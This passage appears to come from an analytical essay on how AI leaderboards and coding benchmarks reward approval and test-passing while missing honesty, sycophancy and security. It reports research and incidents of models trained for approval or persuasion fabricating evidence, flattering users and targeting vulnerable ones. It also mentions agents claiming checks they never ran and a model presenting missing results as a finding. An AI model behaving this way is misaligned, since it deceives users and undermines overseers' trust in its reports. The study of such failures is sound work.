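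That is a fair defence of the score, but it is less reassuring about what the score leaves out. Suppose the true scores of 27 variants have a standard deviation of 20 points, a value Singh and colleagues use as an illustration, and each variant gets 3,000 votes. The winner should then score about 42 points above the average variant, with only about 4 of those points due to luck. The other 38 come from real differences between the variants, so choosing the winner also selects for any trait, good or bad, that goes with being liked. In an early response, Arena stressed that it published only the released model's score. This disappointed Willison, who thought Arena had skipped over the incentive to enter dozens of models and keep the highest scorer.

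Developers can also train on what they learn from Arena. Its data are useful for this because the questions repeat. Of the prompts that Cohere's models received in December 2024, 7.3% came back word for word in January. Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small model on mixtures that differed only in how much Arena data they contained:

| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | Accuracy on MMLU |
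|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 Arena prompts on which a language model picks the better of two answers. In this experiment, the opponent was a small Llama model. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in many academic subjects. The win rate on ArenaHard doubled, while the MMLU score dipped slightly and then mostly recovered. Arena objects that ArenaHard uses no human votes, so a gain on it proves nothing about Arena's own ranking. The objection is reasonable, but the experiment is still a rare controlled test of how training for this sort of contest affects another ability. The effect in this case was very small. The experiment did not test honesty or safety.

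Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to publish the score of every variant and to cap the number tested privately at once, for example at three. Arena promised instead to state that developers may test several variants. Since September 2025, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, Arena has marked the score of any model tested anonymously before release as "preliminary" until enough new votes come in. This corrects for the part of the gain that comes from luck, but a developer can still release whichever variant voters like best.

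### Llama 4 Maverick

Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025 in two sizes, Scout and Maverick. Its announcement reported an Arena score of 1,417 for Maverick, which put it second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The same sentence attributed the score to "an experimental chat version". Willison missed those words at first and added a correction to *Initial impressions of Llama 4* saying that version wasn't the model people could download.

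Arena then published more than 2,000 of the battles to show what voters had been choosing. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) describes the experimental version's answers as consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. When Arena added the version Meta had released, it ranked 32nd.

Scores in that part of the table were often very close together, so a drop of 30 places can reflect a fairly small difference in score. The Decoder notes that an older Qwen model ranked above two widely used Claude models. The comparison still shows that a company can tune a chatbot to do much better with voters. It can't show how the tuning affected honesty or safety, because the published battles contain only prompts, replies and votes. Most users never got the experimental version, so the harm to them was that the advertised score gave them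 little information about the model they could use.

*The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) quotes a later interview in which Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, said that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. Meta's head of generative AI, Ahmad Al-Dahle, had denied at the time that the company trained on test questions. Both statements could be true, since choosing a different model for each test doesn't require seeing the questions in advance.

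The released Maverick had a serious weakness with long texts, which voters couldn't find within Arena's limit of 12,000 characters, or roughly 3,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read). Fiction.live, a site for interactive stories, tests how well models follow the plot of a long text, a skill that Meta was advertising. With texts of 120,000 tokens, Maverick got 28.1% of the questions right and Gemini 2.5 Pro got 90.6%, though the two names were only a few points apart at the top of Arena's ranking. Al-Dahle blamed the uneven early results on services that hadn't yet set the models up properly, which may account for part of the gap on the Fiction.live test.

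### Adjusting for length and formatting

By the time of the Llama 4 launch, Arena already had a partial remedy for long, heavily formatted answers. In *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang had added four terms to the Bradley-Terry formula, for the differences between the two replies in length, headings, bold text and lists. In effect, Arena estimates how much these features influence votes and removes that influence from each model's rating.

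The length term is the difference between the two replies' lengths divided by their sum. A 20-token difference gives a term of 0.02 for replies of 500 and 520 tokens, but 0.33 for replies of 20 and 40 tokens.

Suppose a model wins 60% of its battles against an average rival, a lead of about 70 points. If its replies are usually longer, and a model would win 55% of battles against an equally good rival through extra length alone, then length accounts for about 35 of those points, and adjusting for it cuts the lead by about half.

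Li and colleagues found that length mattered far more than the other three features. After the adjustment, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini, two small models that had ranked surprisingly high, fell below most of the leading models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially, and on difficult prompts Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose to a tie for first place. The experimental Maverick fell from second to fifth, a much smaller drop than the 30 places between it and the released model. Either the tuning had improved more than length and formatting, or it had added other things voters like that the four features don't capture.

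By October 2026 the adjusted ranking was the default view, according to LLM Reference's *Chatbot Arena*. Arena has also corrected for other biases. In May 2026 it began counting votes from battles that interrupt an ordinary chat. It found that these voters favoured the reply on the left, and that a model had an advantage if a model from the same developer had written the earlier part of the conversation.

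These corrections rest on observed votes, not on experiments. Li and colleagues acknowledge that an answer may be long because it works through the problem step by step, in which case the adjustment takes away credit the model deserves. The adjustment can also miss flattery, since an answer that agrees with a user's mistake may be no longer than one that corrects it, and needs no bold text. Arena later developed another adjustment for how positive a reply sounds, which comes closer to measuring flattery, but a model can endorse a false belief in a neutral tone. Once the default ranking discounts length, developers have less reason to pad their answers, but they still have just as much reason to please voters in ways that nobody has thought to measure.

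### Grok 4.1

xAI's Grok 4.1 joined Arena's ranking on 17 November 2025. The Decoder reported that its reasoning version came first and the version that answers directly came second. Arena was already adjusting for style by default in August, so these placements probably took length and formatting into account.

The model card that xAI published the same day includes measurements of some things voters couldn't see. The table shows three of these results beside the rankings. Lower numbers are better for all three.

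| | Grok 4 | Grok 4.1, reasoning | Grok 4.1, direct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena rank | 33 | 1 | 2 |
| Sycophancy rate | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.23 |
| Dishonesty rate on MASK | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.46 |
| Success at manipulating another model | 0.13 | 0.00 | Not given |

The rise in sycophancy is too large to be due to chance. The card doesn't give the number of questions, but even with only 200, an increase from 0.07 to 0.19 would be more than three times its standard error. The increase on MASK, the test of honesty under pressure, is smaller and less certain.

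Other properties improved. In the manipulation test, the model has to trick another chatbot into saying a secret word, and Grok 4.1 never managed it. In its announcement, xAI also reported a lower hallucination rate than before. So the new Grok made fewer factual errors but was more willing to go along with the user's. Both can happen at once because the hallucination test measures accuracy without pressure from the user, while the sycophancy test measures how the model responds to that pressure. A company that reports only the hallucination rate can truthfully describe its model as more reliable, even if the model has become more sycophantic.

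In the card, xAI says that training reduced both lying and sycophancy, although the card's table shows higher rates of both than for Grok 4. xAI gives no figures for Grok 4.1 without this training. If the training did work, something else in the update, perhaps the work on style and personality, raised sycophancy by more than the training reduced it.

The English-only error in xAI's earlier cards rules out any comparison of refusal rates, so readers can't tell from the cards whether the true rate improved or worsened between the two models. Grok 4.1 answered 7% of harmful requests in its reasoning version and 5% in its direct version. When it could act as an agent, carrying out tasks such as fraud step by step, the figures were 14% and 4%.

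This one before-and-after pair shows that a model can go from 33rd place to first while becoming clearly more sycophantic, so a rise in the ranking doesn't guarantee improvement elsewhere. It doesn't establish that competing for votes caused the change, because no known version of Grok 4.1 went through the same process without the attention to users' preferences. It also doesn't show how often this happens.

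The two versions of Grok 4.1 don't settle the matter either, because two models are far too few to estimate a correlation. The version that voters preferred was less sycophantic than the other but did worse on MASK. Developers have access to many more models, such as xAI's preliminary builds and Meta's 27 variants. If either company compared each variant's sycophancy with its votes, it would know whether voters tend to prefer the more sycophantic variants. Neither has published such a comparison, and Arena's rules keep the scores of rejected variants private.

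Later evidence about Grok is more encouraging, though it concerns different failings. In October 2026 Arena launched an Alignment Index, based on 90,000 sessions in which 27 models worked as agents for real users. Grok 4.7 was among the highest scorers, and alignment had improved across generations of models. The index counts failures such as deleting files without permission and claiming to have run checks that were never run. A model could avoid these failures and still give users false information, such as that baking soda contains nitrogen.

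## Experiments with models trained to please an audience

Grok 4.1 became more sycophantic as it rose in Arena's ranking, but comparing two versions of a commercial model can't show whether pursuing votes caused this. Researchers can test the cause more directly by training a model only on an audience's approval and measuring its honesty before and after. The implications for real chatbots depend on whether real people reward flattery, which several groups have also tested.

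### What people prefer

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) analyzed existing data on which answers people preferred. Answers that matched the user's views were more likely to be preferred. People sometimes chose a convincingly written sycophantic answer over a correct one. Preference models, which developers train to predict human choices and then use to reward chatbots, sometimes scored such answers higher too.

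*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the most realistic one, 800 people talked with a model for eight rounds about a conflict from their own lives, and the model either took their side or didn't. The table shows how much the sycophantic model changed their answers on seven-point scales.

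| What people rated | Effect of the sycophantic model |
|---|---|
| Quality of the responses | +0.46 |
| Trust in the model's ability | +0.43 |
| Trust in the model's integrity | +0.45 |
| Likelihood of using it again | +0.61 |
| Belief that they had been in the right | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −0.49 |

The comparison model disapproved of what users had done, so the ratings could reflect a dislike of criticism more than a taste for flattery. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) added a neutral option. In the study, 500 people talked briefly about a personal problem with three unlabelled versions of GPT-4o, one that agreed with them, one that stayed neutral and one that challenged them. All three had the same instructions on tone. When asked which version they most wanted to keep talking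 to, 54.6% picked the sycophantic one. They tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than people who picked another version to say that their choice gave the most useful advice.

The study's published test statistic implies that the other two versions got about 25% and 20% of the choices. In the Bradley-Terry model that Arena uses, shares like these would give the winning version a lead of roughly 135 points over the runner-up. Leads at the top of Arena's ranking are usually far smaller, though the comparison is rough because many Arena voters are programmers with technical questions.

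People may also reward a model for false claims that they can't check. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 3,996 Americans in which models were instructed to argue for or against a conspiracy theory that the participant was unsure about. People whose model argued for the theory rated the model as more informative and collaborative, and reported more trust in AI, than people whose model debunked the theory.

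Approval doesn't keep rising with flattery, however. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave GPT-5.4-mini four sets of instructions and had 200 people each discuss policy questions with one version. Satisfaction ratings averaged 3.76 out of 5 for the version told to put accuracy first and 4.41 for the model with no special instructions. Two versions told to be more agreeable did no better than the plain model.

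In a separate test, the researchers asked factual questions and kept pressing for a wrong answer. The accuracy-first version gave the correct final answer 82% of the time, the plain model 60%, the mildly sycophantic version 45% and the strongly sycophantic one 9%. A developer choosing by user ratings would reject the most accurate version and have little reason to prefer the plain model to the least accurate one. But with only about 50 people per version, the study could have missed small differences in approval. The participants also discussed matters of opinion, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard, so they had little chance to notice a model abandoning a correct answer.

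### Moloch's Bargain

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over simulated audiences. They set up three contests, in which the models wrote sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign statements from politicians' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. They instructed the models to stay faithful to the source in all three.

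For every product, politician or article, the model wrote two messages. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, then played 20 audience members with different personalities, each of whom commented on both messages and chose one. El and Zou used the choices in two ways:

- Rejection fine-tuning discards the message that lost the vote and trains the model to produce the winner, along with the reasoning that led to it.
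- Text feedback does the same, and also trains the model to predict what each audience member thought of the two messages.

They then compared the trained models with the untrained ones on 1,024 new products, politicians or articles, and used GPT-4o to check every message for harmful content. These are the results for text feedback. The win rate is the share of audience choices that went to the trained model, so 50% would mean no improvement.

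| | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Sales: win rate | 50.5% | 55.9% |
| Sales: misrepresentation | 0.9% → 1.3% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Elections: win rate | 53.0% | 54.9% |
| Elections: invented figures | 5.7% → 7.2% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Elections: populist language | 26.7% → 29.9% | 23.0% → 25.0% |
| Social media: win rate | 57.5% | 52.4% |
| Social media: invented figures | 1.7% → 4.8% | 7.8% → 5.5% |
| Social media: encouraging unsafe acts | 1.6% → 1.9% | 1.0% → 1.4% |

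Nine of the ten harm rates rose. In one pair of examples, the untrained model's pitch for a watch case didn't mention the material, while the trained model's pitch described it as soft silicone, which appears nowhere in the product description. In another, a news article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing, but the trained model's post gave the number as 80.

The abstract reports these results as percentage increases, which look much larger. The best known is a 188.6% rise in disinformation on social media alongside a 7.5% gain in engagement. Both figures come from the same Qwen model. The number of its posts with invented figures rose from about 17 in 1,024 to 49, too large an increase to attribute to chance. For sales and elections, the abstract combines figures from different training runs. It pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the Llama model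 that gained 6.3% had a rise of only 5.7%. The 14.0% rise comes from the Llama model trained on text feedback and amounts to three or four more deceptive pitches in 1,024, which could easily be chance.

### How El and Zou counted deception

The test for disinformation flags any message with a number or quantitative claim that isn't in the source. It catches the wrong death toll but misses a false statement without a number, and it would also flag a true figure that the model added from memory. The test for misrepresentation flags any pitch that recommends, justifies or plays down unfair or deceptive business practices. It doesn't directly check whether the pitch contradicts the product description. The test for populism checks for phrases such as "take back", which are not dishonest in themselves.

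El and Zou checked GPT-4o's verdicts by hand on 20 messages per test. Its verdicts mostly matched theirs, but it missed four of the ten messages that encouraged unsafe acts. Ten harmless messages per test are also too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of a few per cent, and most of the rates in the table are no higher than that.

The simulated audience is another weakness. Its personalities come from a dataset that includes film characters, such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*, and its members couldn't look anything up. El and Zou acknowledge that real users might recognise fabrications and penalise them. To see whether the gains carried over to people, they showed 38 participants pairs of sales pitches from Llama before and after training. The participants chose the trained model's pitch in 56.2% of 925 comparisons, close to the simulated result. This shows that people preferred the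 new pitches overall, but not whether they preferred the misleading ones.

El and Zou also repeated the experiment with audience members described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. The trained models gained at least as much approval as before on average, but the harm was less consistent. Across the eight combinations of two audiences, two models and two training methods, misrepresentation and populist language rose every time, but invented figures on social media fell in five. Whether training led the models to invent more figures therefore depended on the model and the audience, as one would expect from a correlated response.

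The small effects are also unsurprising, because picking the better of two messages is mild selection and each model went through its training data only once.

### Stronger training

Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, applied much more optimisation pressure in a setting where fabrication is easier to recognise. They used records of criminal trials at London's Old Bailey. A small Qwen model played the prosecutor and had three turns to convince a larger Qwen model, playing a juror, that the defendant was guilty. The prosecutor had a fixed list of evidence, so any evidence it cited that was not on the list was fabricated. Its reward was the rise in the juror's stated probability of conviction, plus a small bonus for correct formatting.

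When the juror initially put the probability of guilt at 10%, the untrained 4-billion-parameter prosecutor raised it by an average of 49 percentage points. After 100 steps of reinforcement learning, the average rise was 86 points. Fabricated claims increased from about one per trial to more than six. They also increased when the researchers gave the trained models other tasks, such as persuading a buyer to view a house.

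Sound arguments could also persuade the juror. Over 8,800 trials, appeals to logic were associated with larger shifts in belief, but so were misrepresenting and inventing evidence. The reward did not distinguish between these tactics.

Some of the fabrication that looks like lying was error. Wei and colleagues asked the models whether the evidence supported claims that the same models had invented, and the models sometimes answered that it did. Optimising for persuasion made both this mistake and lying more common.

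This is the closest thing to an independent replication of El and Zou's result, and the effect is much larger. The match isn't exact, because the prosecutor had to change a juror's mind rather than be liked. In an earlier experiment, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) rewarded approval directly by training models on ratings from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving properly with everyone else. A developer who checked a random sample of conversations could easily miss the manipulation.

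### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Three days later it began withdrawing the update because the model had become too sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the new version validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

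The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, including changes to how the model used its memory of past conversations, had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. The case shows a similar failure in a product people were using, but it is weaker evidence of cause than the experiments because OpenAI did not publish a comparison that isolates the effect of the ratings.

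The model did well on OpenAI's usual internal evaluations, and the small share of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers, however, said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI's release checks didn't include a test for sycophancy, although its published guidelines for model behaviour discouraged it and its staff had discussed the risk. OpenAI released the model because of the users' ratings, and later called this the wrong decision.

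All of these signals were internal to OpenAI. Its account mentions no public leaderboard, so the episode is evidence about optimising for approval, not about competing for rank. OpenAI first blamed too much focus on short-term feedback, in a statement reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on its user forum. The ratings that favoured release may have missed reactions that take longer to form, and a vote on Arena after a single reply has the same limitation.

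*CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a similar problem with another commercial chatbot. Users tended to click thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when chatbots often say something flattering. The developers concluded that these ratings were unsuitable as a direct reward in reinforcement learning, but they still use them to help rank candidate responses for training.

After the withdrawal, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release checks and give more weight to expert testers. It also promised to block a release over problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even when users' ratings were good. These changes did not eliminate sycophancy. GPT-5.4-mini, which Naveed and Fain tested, came out well after the promise. Without special instructions, it agreed with users' stated views 72% to 80% of the time on three sets of questions where a neutral model would average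 50%. The study didn't include GPT-4o, so it can't show whether OpenAI's newer models are less sycophantic than that one.

### Reducing sycophancy on purpose

Part of the behaviour comes from the training developers do after pretraining, which suggests that they can change it. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of open models, saved at different stages of training. Models fresh from pretraining rarely dropped an answer because a user objected, but every version with later training did. Later training includes imitating example answers as well as optimising for human preferences, so optimising for preferences may not be the only cause.

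Even changing a model's instructions can help. Telling GPT-5.4-mini to put accuracy first reduced its agreement with users from 72% to 55% on one of the three sets of questions, while its score on a general knowledge test barely changed, from 54% to 53%. But unlike temperature scaling on ImageNet, this change somewhat reduced the approval that a ranking by votes would measure.

Naveed and Fain couldn't tell whether users disliked the disagreement itself or how the model expressed it. Other evidence suggests that a friendlier tone wouldn't be enough for a developer to get both honesty and approval. Cheng and colleagues varied the style of the responses separately, and a warm, human-like style did not significantly raise ratings of quality. Training for warmth may even make matters worse. *Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (2026) cites a finding by Ibrahim and others that such training makes models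 more likely to go along with factual errors in emotional conversations.

There is less published evidence on retraining a commercial chatbot. xAI reports that such training worked on Grok 4.1, but gives no figures for the model without it. Wei and colleagues published a comparison for their prosecutors, although it concerns misleading persuasion and not sycophancy. They subtracted 0.3 from the model's reward for each type of coercive or misleading tactic it used. A prosecutor that raised the juror's belief by 0.5 using two types of tactic would score 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1, less than the 0 it would score if it used none and left the juror's belief unchanged.

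The penalty reduced the number of these tactics by 57% in the smaller model and 55% in the larger one. Persuasiveness still rose by 27% and 26%, but training on persuasion alone, with simpler instructions, had raised it by 76% in the smaller model and more than doubled it in the larger. The researchers reduced this shortfall by first training the models on honest arguments written by GPT-5.4-mini. Persuasiveness then rose by 31% and 49%, and the tactics fell by 72% and 61%.

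Two other remedies worked less well. Honest examples without a penalty helped at first, but most of the benefit faded as the models continued training for persuasion. Models taught to recognise fabricated evidence became nearly perfect at it but used about as many misleading or coercive tactics as before. The penalty's success needs an independent check, because the same AI judge imposed the penalties and counted the tactics afterwards. A model could have lowered its count partly by learning which tactics the judge fails to detect.

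## Coding agents ranked by tests passed

SWE-bench Verified ranks coding agents, which are language models with tools for reading files, editing code and running programs, on a set of 500 software repairs. It became a standard part of model launches after August 2024. Much of its appeal is that automatic tests determine the score, so an agent can't gain from flattery as a chatbot can when people vote. However, the tests cover only the behaviour that someone thought to test.

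### How SWE-bench Verified grades a patch

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains the procedure. Each problem comes from one of 12 open-source Python projects, where a user reported an issue and a programmer later fixed it. The agent gets the text of the issue and the code from before the fix, and writes a patch (a set of changes to the code).

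The grader applies the agent's patch and runs two groups of tests that the agent hasn't seen. The first group failed on the old code and should pass if the patch fixes the issue. The second group passed on the old code and should still pass if the patch hasn't broken anything else. A problem counts as solved only if every test passes, and the agent's score is the share of problems it solves.

One problem comes from Django, a framework for building websites. Its login code searched the database for a user even when the visitor had given no username. The programmer who fixed this added two lines that stop the search if the username or password is missing. An agent's patch can differ from this fix, as long as it passes the hidden tests.

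Those tests leave out several things that a software team would care about:

- Security is whether an attacker could exploit the new code.
- Readability is whether other programmers can understand the code and maintain it.
- Scope is whether the patch changes only what it needs to change.
- Cost is how much time and computing power the agent used.
- Consistency is whether the agent would succeed if it tried the same problem again.

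### Whether maintainers would accept the patch

In an open-source project, a programmer submits a patch as a pull request (PR), and the project's maintainers decide whether to merge it into the main code. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, recruited four maintainers from three of the 12 projects to review patches by AI agents in the same way. They reviewed 296 patches for 95 issues, and 265 of the patches had passed the tests. The patches came from five models, the oldest released in mid-2024 and the newest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, in September 2025.

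The maintainers also reviewed 47 patches that human programmers had written and the projects had already merged. METR didn't tell them who had written which patch. They accepted only 68% of the human patches, so METR divided each model's merge rate by 68% to account for reviewers rejecting good patches. If the maintainers would have merged a model's patches for 34% of the issues, its adjusted rate is 50%.

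Even after this adjustment, the merge rate was 24 percentage points lower than the pass rate on average, with a standard error of 2.7 points. Maintainers would have turned down about half of the patches that passed. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points.

Some of the rejected patches were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke unrelated code, and some didn't properly solve the reported issue, although every test had passed. The mix of problems varied between models with similar scores. GPT-5 passed the tests on 61 of the 95 issues and Claude Opus 4 on 60, but METR found GPT-5's code quality substantially weaker than that of the Anthropic models. Anthropic's next model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, passed on 63, three more than Opus 4, and improved mainly in code quality. A ranking by tests passed would have shown almost no difference among the three models.

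The comparison with human programmers isn't quite fair to the agents. They had one attempt each, whereas people usually revise a patch after reviewers comment on it, and METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems. The maintainers may also have recognised some of the human patches. On the other hand, METR told the maintainers not to mind if a patch lacked its own tests, which they would normally expect.

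The adjusted merge rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the pass rate. This is weak evidence of slower growth, since the standard error is 5.5 points. Among models that held the record when they came out, the difference was 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1.

The merge rate can rise more slowly than the pass rate without the passing patches getting worse. If maintainers always accept half of the passing patches, the merge rate gains one percentage point for every two the pass rate gains. METR's counts imply that the pass rate rose by about 28 points a year and the adjusted merge rate by about 18. Averaged over the five models, the adjusted merge rate was about 57% of the pass rate. If that share had stayed constant, the adjusted merge rate would have risen by about 16 points a year. So the quality of passing patches seems to have held steady or improved a little while the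 number of passes doubled.

### Working code with security holes

Maintainers look for many things at once, and none of METR's categories covers security alone. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested security directly in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, using a benchmark called SusVibes. Vibe coding means describing a program in ordinary language and accepting the agent's code with little or no review.

To build the benchmark, the researchers searched open-source projects for changes that fixed a security vulnerability. For each one, they took the version before the fix, deleted the whole feature containing the vulnerability, and asked agents to rewrite it. The request described what the feature should do without mentioning the security risk. One set of tests checked whether the new code worked, and another whether it was secure. People reviewed the security tests and rewrote those that would have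 rejected an equally secure solution.

The best combination was Claude 4 Sonnet with SWE-agent, an agent framework that gives the model its tools and instructions. It got 106 of the 186 features working, but only 22 of those were also secure.

In one failure, the agent rewrote Django's function for checking passwords. If an account had no usable password, the agent's version returned an answer immediately. Django's own version runs a dummy check in that case, so that every login attempt takes about the same time. An attacker could use this timing difference to find out which usernames exist, and then send those people phishing emails. A test that checks only whether the function returns the right answer would miss this flaw.

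Zhao and colleagues tested agents only on features that a human programmer had once written insecurely. They conclude that someone who accepts code once it works will introduce a vulnerability around 80% of the time, but that figure applies only to tasks like these. It also can't show whether agents write less secure code than people do, because the original programmers would have scored zero for security.

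In the one comparison the study allows between generations of a model, Gemini 3 Pro got far more features working than Gemini 2.5 Pro in all three frameworks. The table gives the number of working features out of 186, with the older model first.

| Framework | Working | Working and secure | Working but insecure |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent | 34 → 69 | 12 → 24 | 22 → 45 |
| OpenHands | 37 → 94 | 15 → 20 | 22 → 74 |
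| Claude Code | 24 → 65 | 7 → 12 | 17 → 53 |

The newer model produced a larger number of secure features than the older model in every framework, but it also produced two to three times as many insecure features. In two of the three frameworks, the share of working code that was secure fell sharply.

Part of that fall could come from the extra tasks the newer model completed, which may have been harder to make secure. Zhao and colleagues therefore compared the models on tasks that all of them got working. Averaged over the frameworks, Gemini 2.5 Pro's code was secure on 30.4% of these tasks and Gemini 3 Pro's on 21.4%. The newer model did better in SWE-agent and worse in the other two. These shares rest on at most 37 tasks per framework, so they are weak evidence that security got worse, but better evidence that it didn't improve as much as the models' ability to complete tasks.

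The study's four models ranked in exactly the opposite order for security on shared tasks as they did for working features. Claude 4 Sonnet completed the most features and had the lowest secure share, 18.3%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro completed the fewest and had the highest. If the two properties were unrelated, an exact reversal would occur by chance about one time in 24. The pattern is suggestive, but two of the secure shares differ by less than a percentage point, and all four models date from 2025.

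The standard instructions already included a general reminder about security, and adding more guidance helped only a little. When the researchers also told Claude 4 Sonnet which type of weakness to avoid, secure features rose from 22 to 28 and working ones fell from 106 to 103. When the agent had to pick the likely weaknesses from a list itself, 27 features were secure but only 93 worked. A developer that cared only about working features would have no reason to take either precaution, although the drop from 106 to 103 is small enough to be chance.

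### Succeeding on the same task twice

A benchmark score usually comes from a single run. An agent that solves half of the problems in that run may solve the same half every time, or it may have an even chance on each problem. Users would much prefer the first kind of agent, because they could learn what to use it for.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measured this difference by running every task five times. If *p* is the share of runs in which an agent solves a task, its consistency on that task is

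(2*p* − 1)²,

and its overall score is the average over all tasks. An agent that solves a task in all five runs, or in none, gets 1. Four successes out of five give (1.6 − 1)² = 0.36, and three give only 0.04. The researchers also measured how much the agent's sequence of actions and its use of time and money varied between runs.

To measure predictability, they asked each agent after a task how confident it was that it had succeeded, and calculated three measures from the answers. Calibration is measured with the same expected calibration error as in the ImageNet studies. Discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen success got a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen failure. The Brier score reflects both.

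Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models, from GPT-4 Turbo to 2026 models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on tasks from two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve browsing the web and working with files, and τ-bench simulates customer service for an airline. Neither benchmark tests software repair, so the results apply to coding agents only by analogy.

Accuracy improved substantially over the 24 months that these models span. A combined score for consistency, predictability and robustness rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. The separate measures moved differently:

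| Property | Change as accuracy rose |
|---|---|
| Calibration | Noticeably better in recent models |
| Discrimination | Generally better on τ-bench, no better on GAIA and worse in some recent models |
| Consistency of success | Still low, with little improvement |
| Sensitivity to rewording | Modest improvement in the latest models |
| Violations of the task's rules | Markedly fewer in recent models |

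The researchers take the progress on calibration and rule violations as a sign that developers had trained for these properties. That fits the theory of effort diversion, but the study has no information about what the developers did.

Small models were often at least as consistent as large ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to approach a task and so vary more from run to run. The way consistency is scored may also explain part of the pattern, since a weak model that fails a task in all five runs also gets a perfect 1. This scoring could hide progress too. A model that goes from never solving a task to solving it in three runs out of five becomes more useful but loses nearly all of its consistency on that task.

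An agent with an 80% chance of solving a task has only a 33% chance of solving it five times in a row. This inconsistency matters less when someone checks the work. A programmer who reads every patch can throw away the failures, which may be why coding assistants became popular despite them. When a company lets an agent issue refunds unattended, nobody catches the mistakes before the money goes out.

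There is less evidence about cost than about the other properties the score leaves out. Rabanser and colleagues found that agents' use of computing power varied widely between runs of the same task, especially on GAIA. But this variation measures how predictable an agent's cost is, and an agent with a predictable cost could still be expensive.

### Graded like an employee

In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) describe how Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, tested models on its own ordinary work, such as designing a chart or planning a research project. People checked the results against a list of requirements that an employee would have to meet. If a model met them all, Epoch could hand the task over to it.

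In October, the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the requirements on average. But Epoch would have rejected every one of these results or sent it back for changes, and the models tended to meet the easier requirements, so the score doesn't mean they could do 65% of the job. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment, it limited the length of answers so tightly that 22% of the runs produced none. It then presented the missing answers as a finding about the models it was testing.

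Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reported in November that none of six next-generation models met the employee standard, including the two that led the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one number. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #195*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 were level on that index. Leading the index therefore didn't mean that a model could take over an employee's work.

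The October round had only 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*), so a few results could change a model's average considerably. The tasks also go well beyond programming. Hong and colleagues found that the models did better at clearly defined work, such as coding, than at open-ended work, such as picking up a pattern from examples, so bad code is probably not the main reason they fell short.

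A single index can also hide differences between kinds of benchmarks. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* puts GPT-6 Astra ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 on Epoch's overall index, 166 to 164, but three points behind on the software benchmarks alone.

### Repairing the tests

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 because it had concluded that the benchmark no longer measured even the ability to fix software. The decision had little to do with security or readability.

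The first reason was faulty tests. Engineers reviewed 138 problems that an older OpenAI model, o3, had not solved reliably in 64 attempts, and found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). For example, one set of tests required a function called "get_annotation", a name that doesn't appear in the issue description, so a correct patch that used any other name would fail. The 82 faulty problems make up 16% of the benchmark, so an agent without inside knowledge could hardly score much above 84%, and the record had already reached 80.9%.

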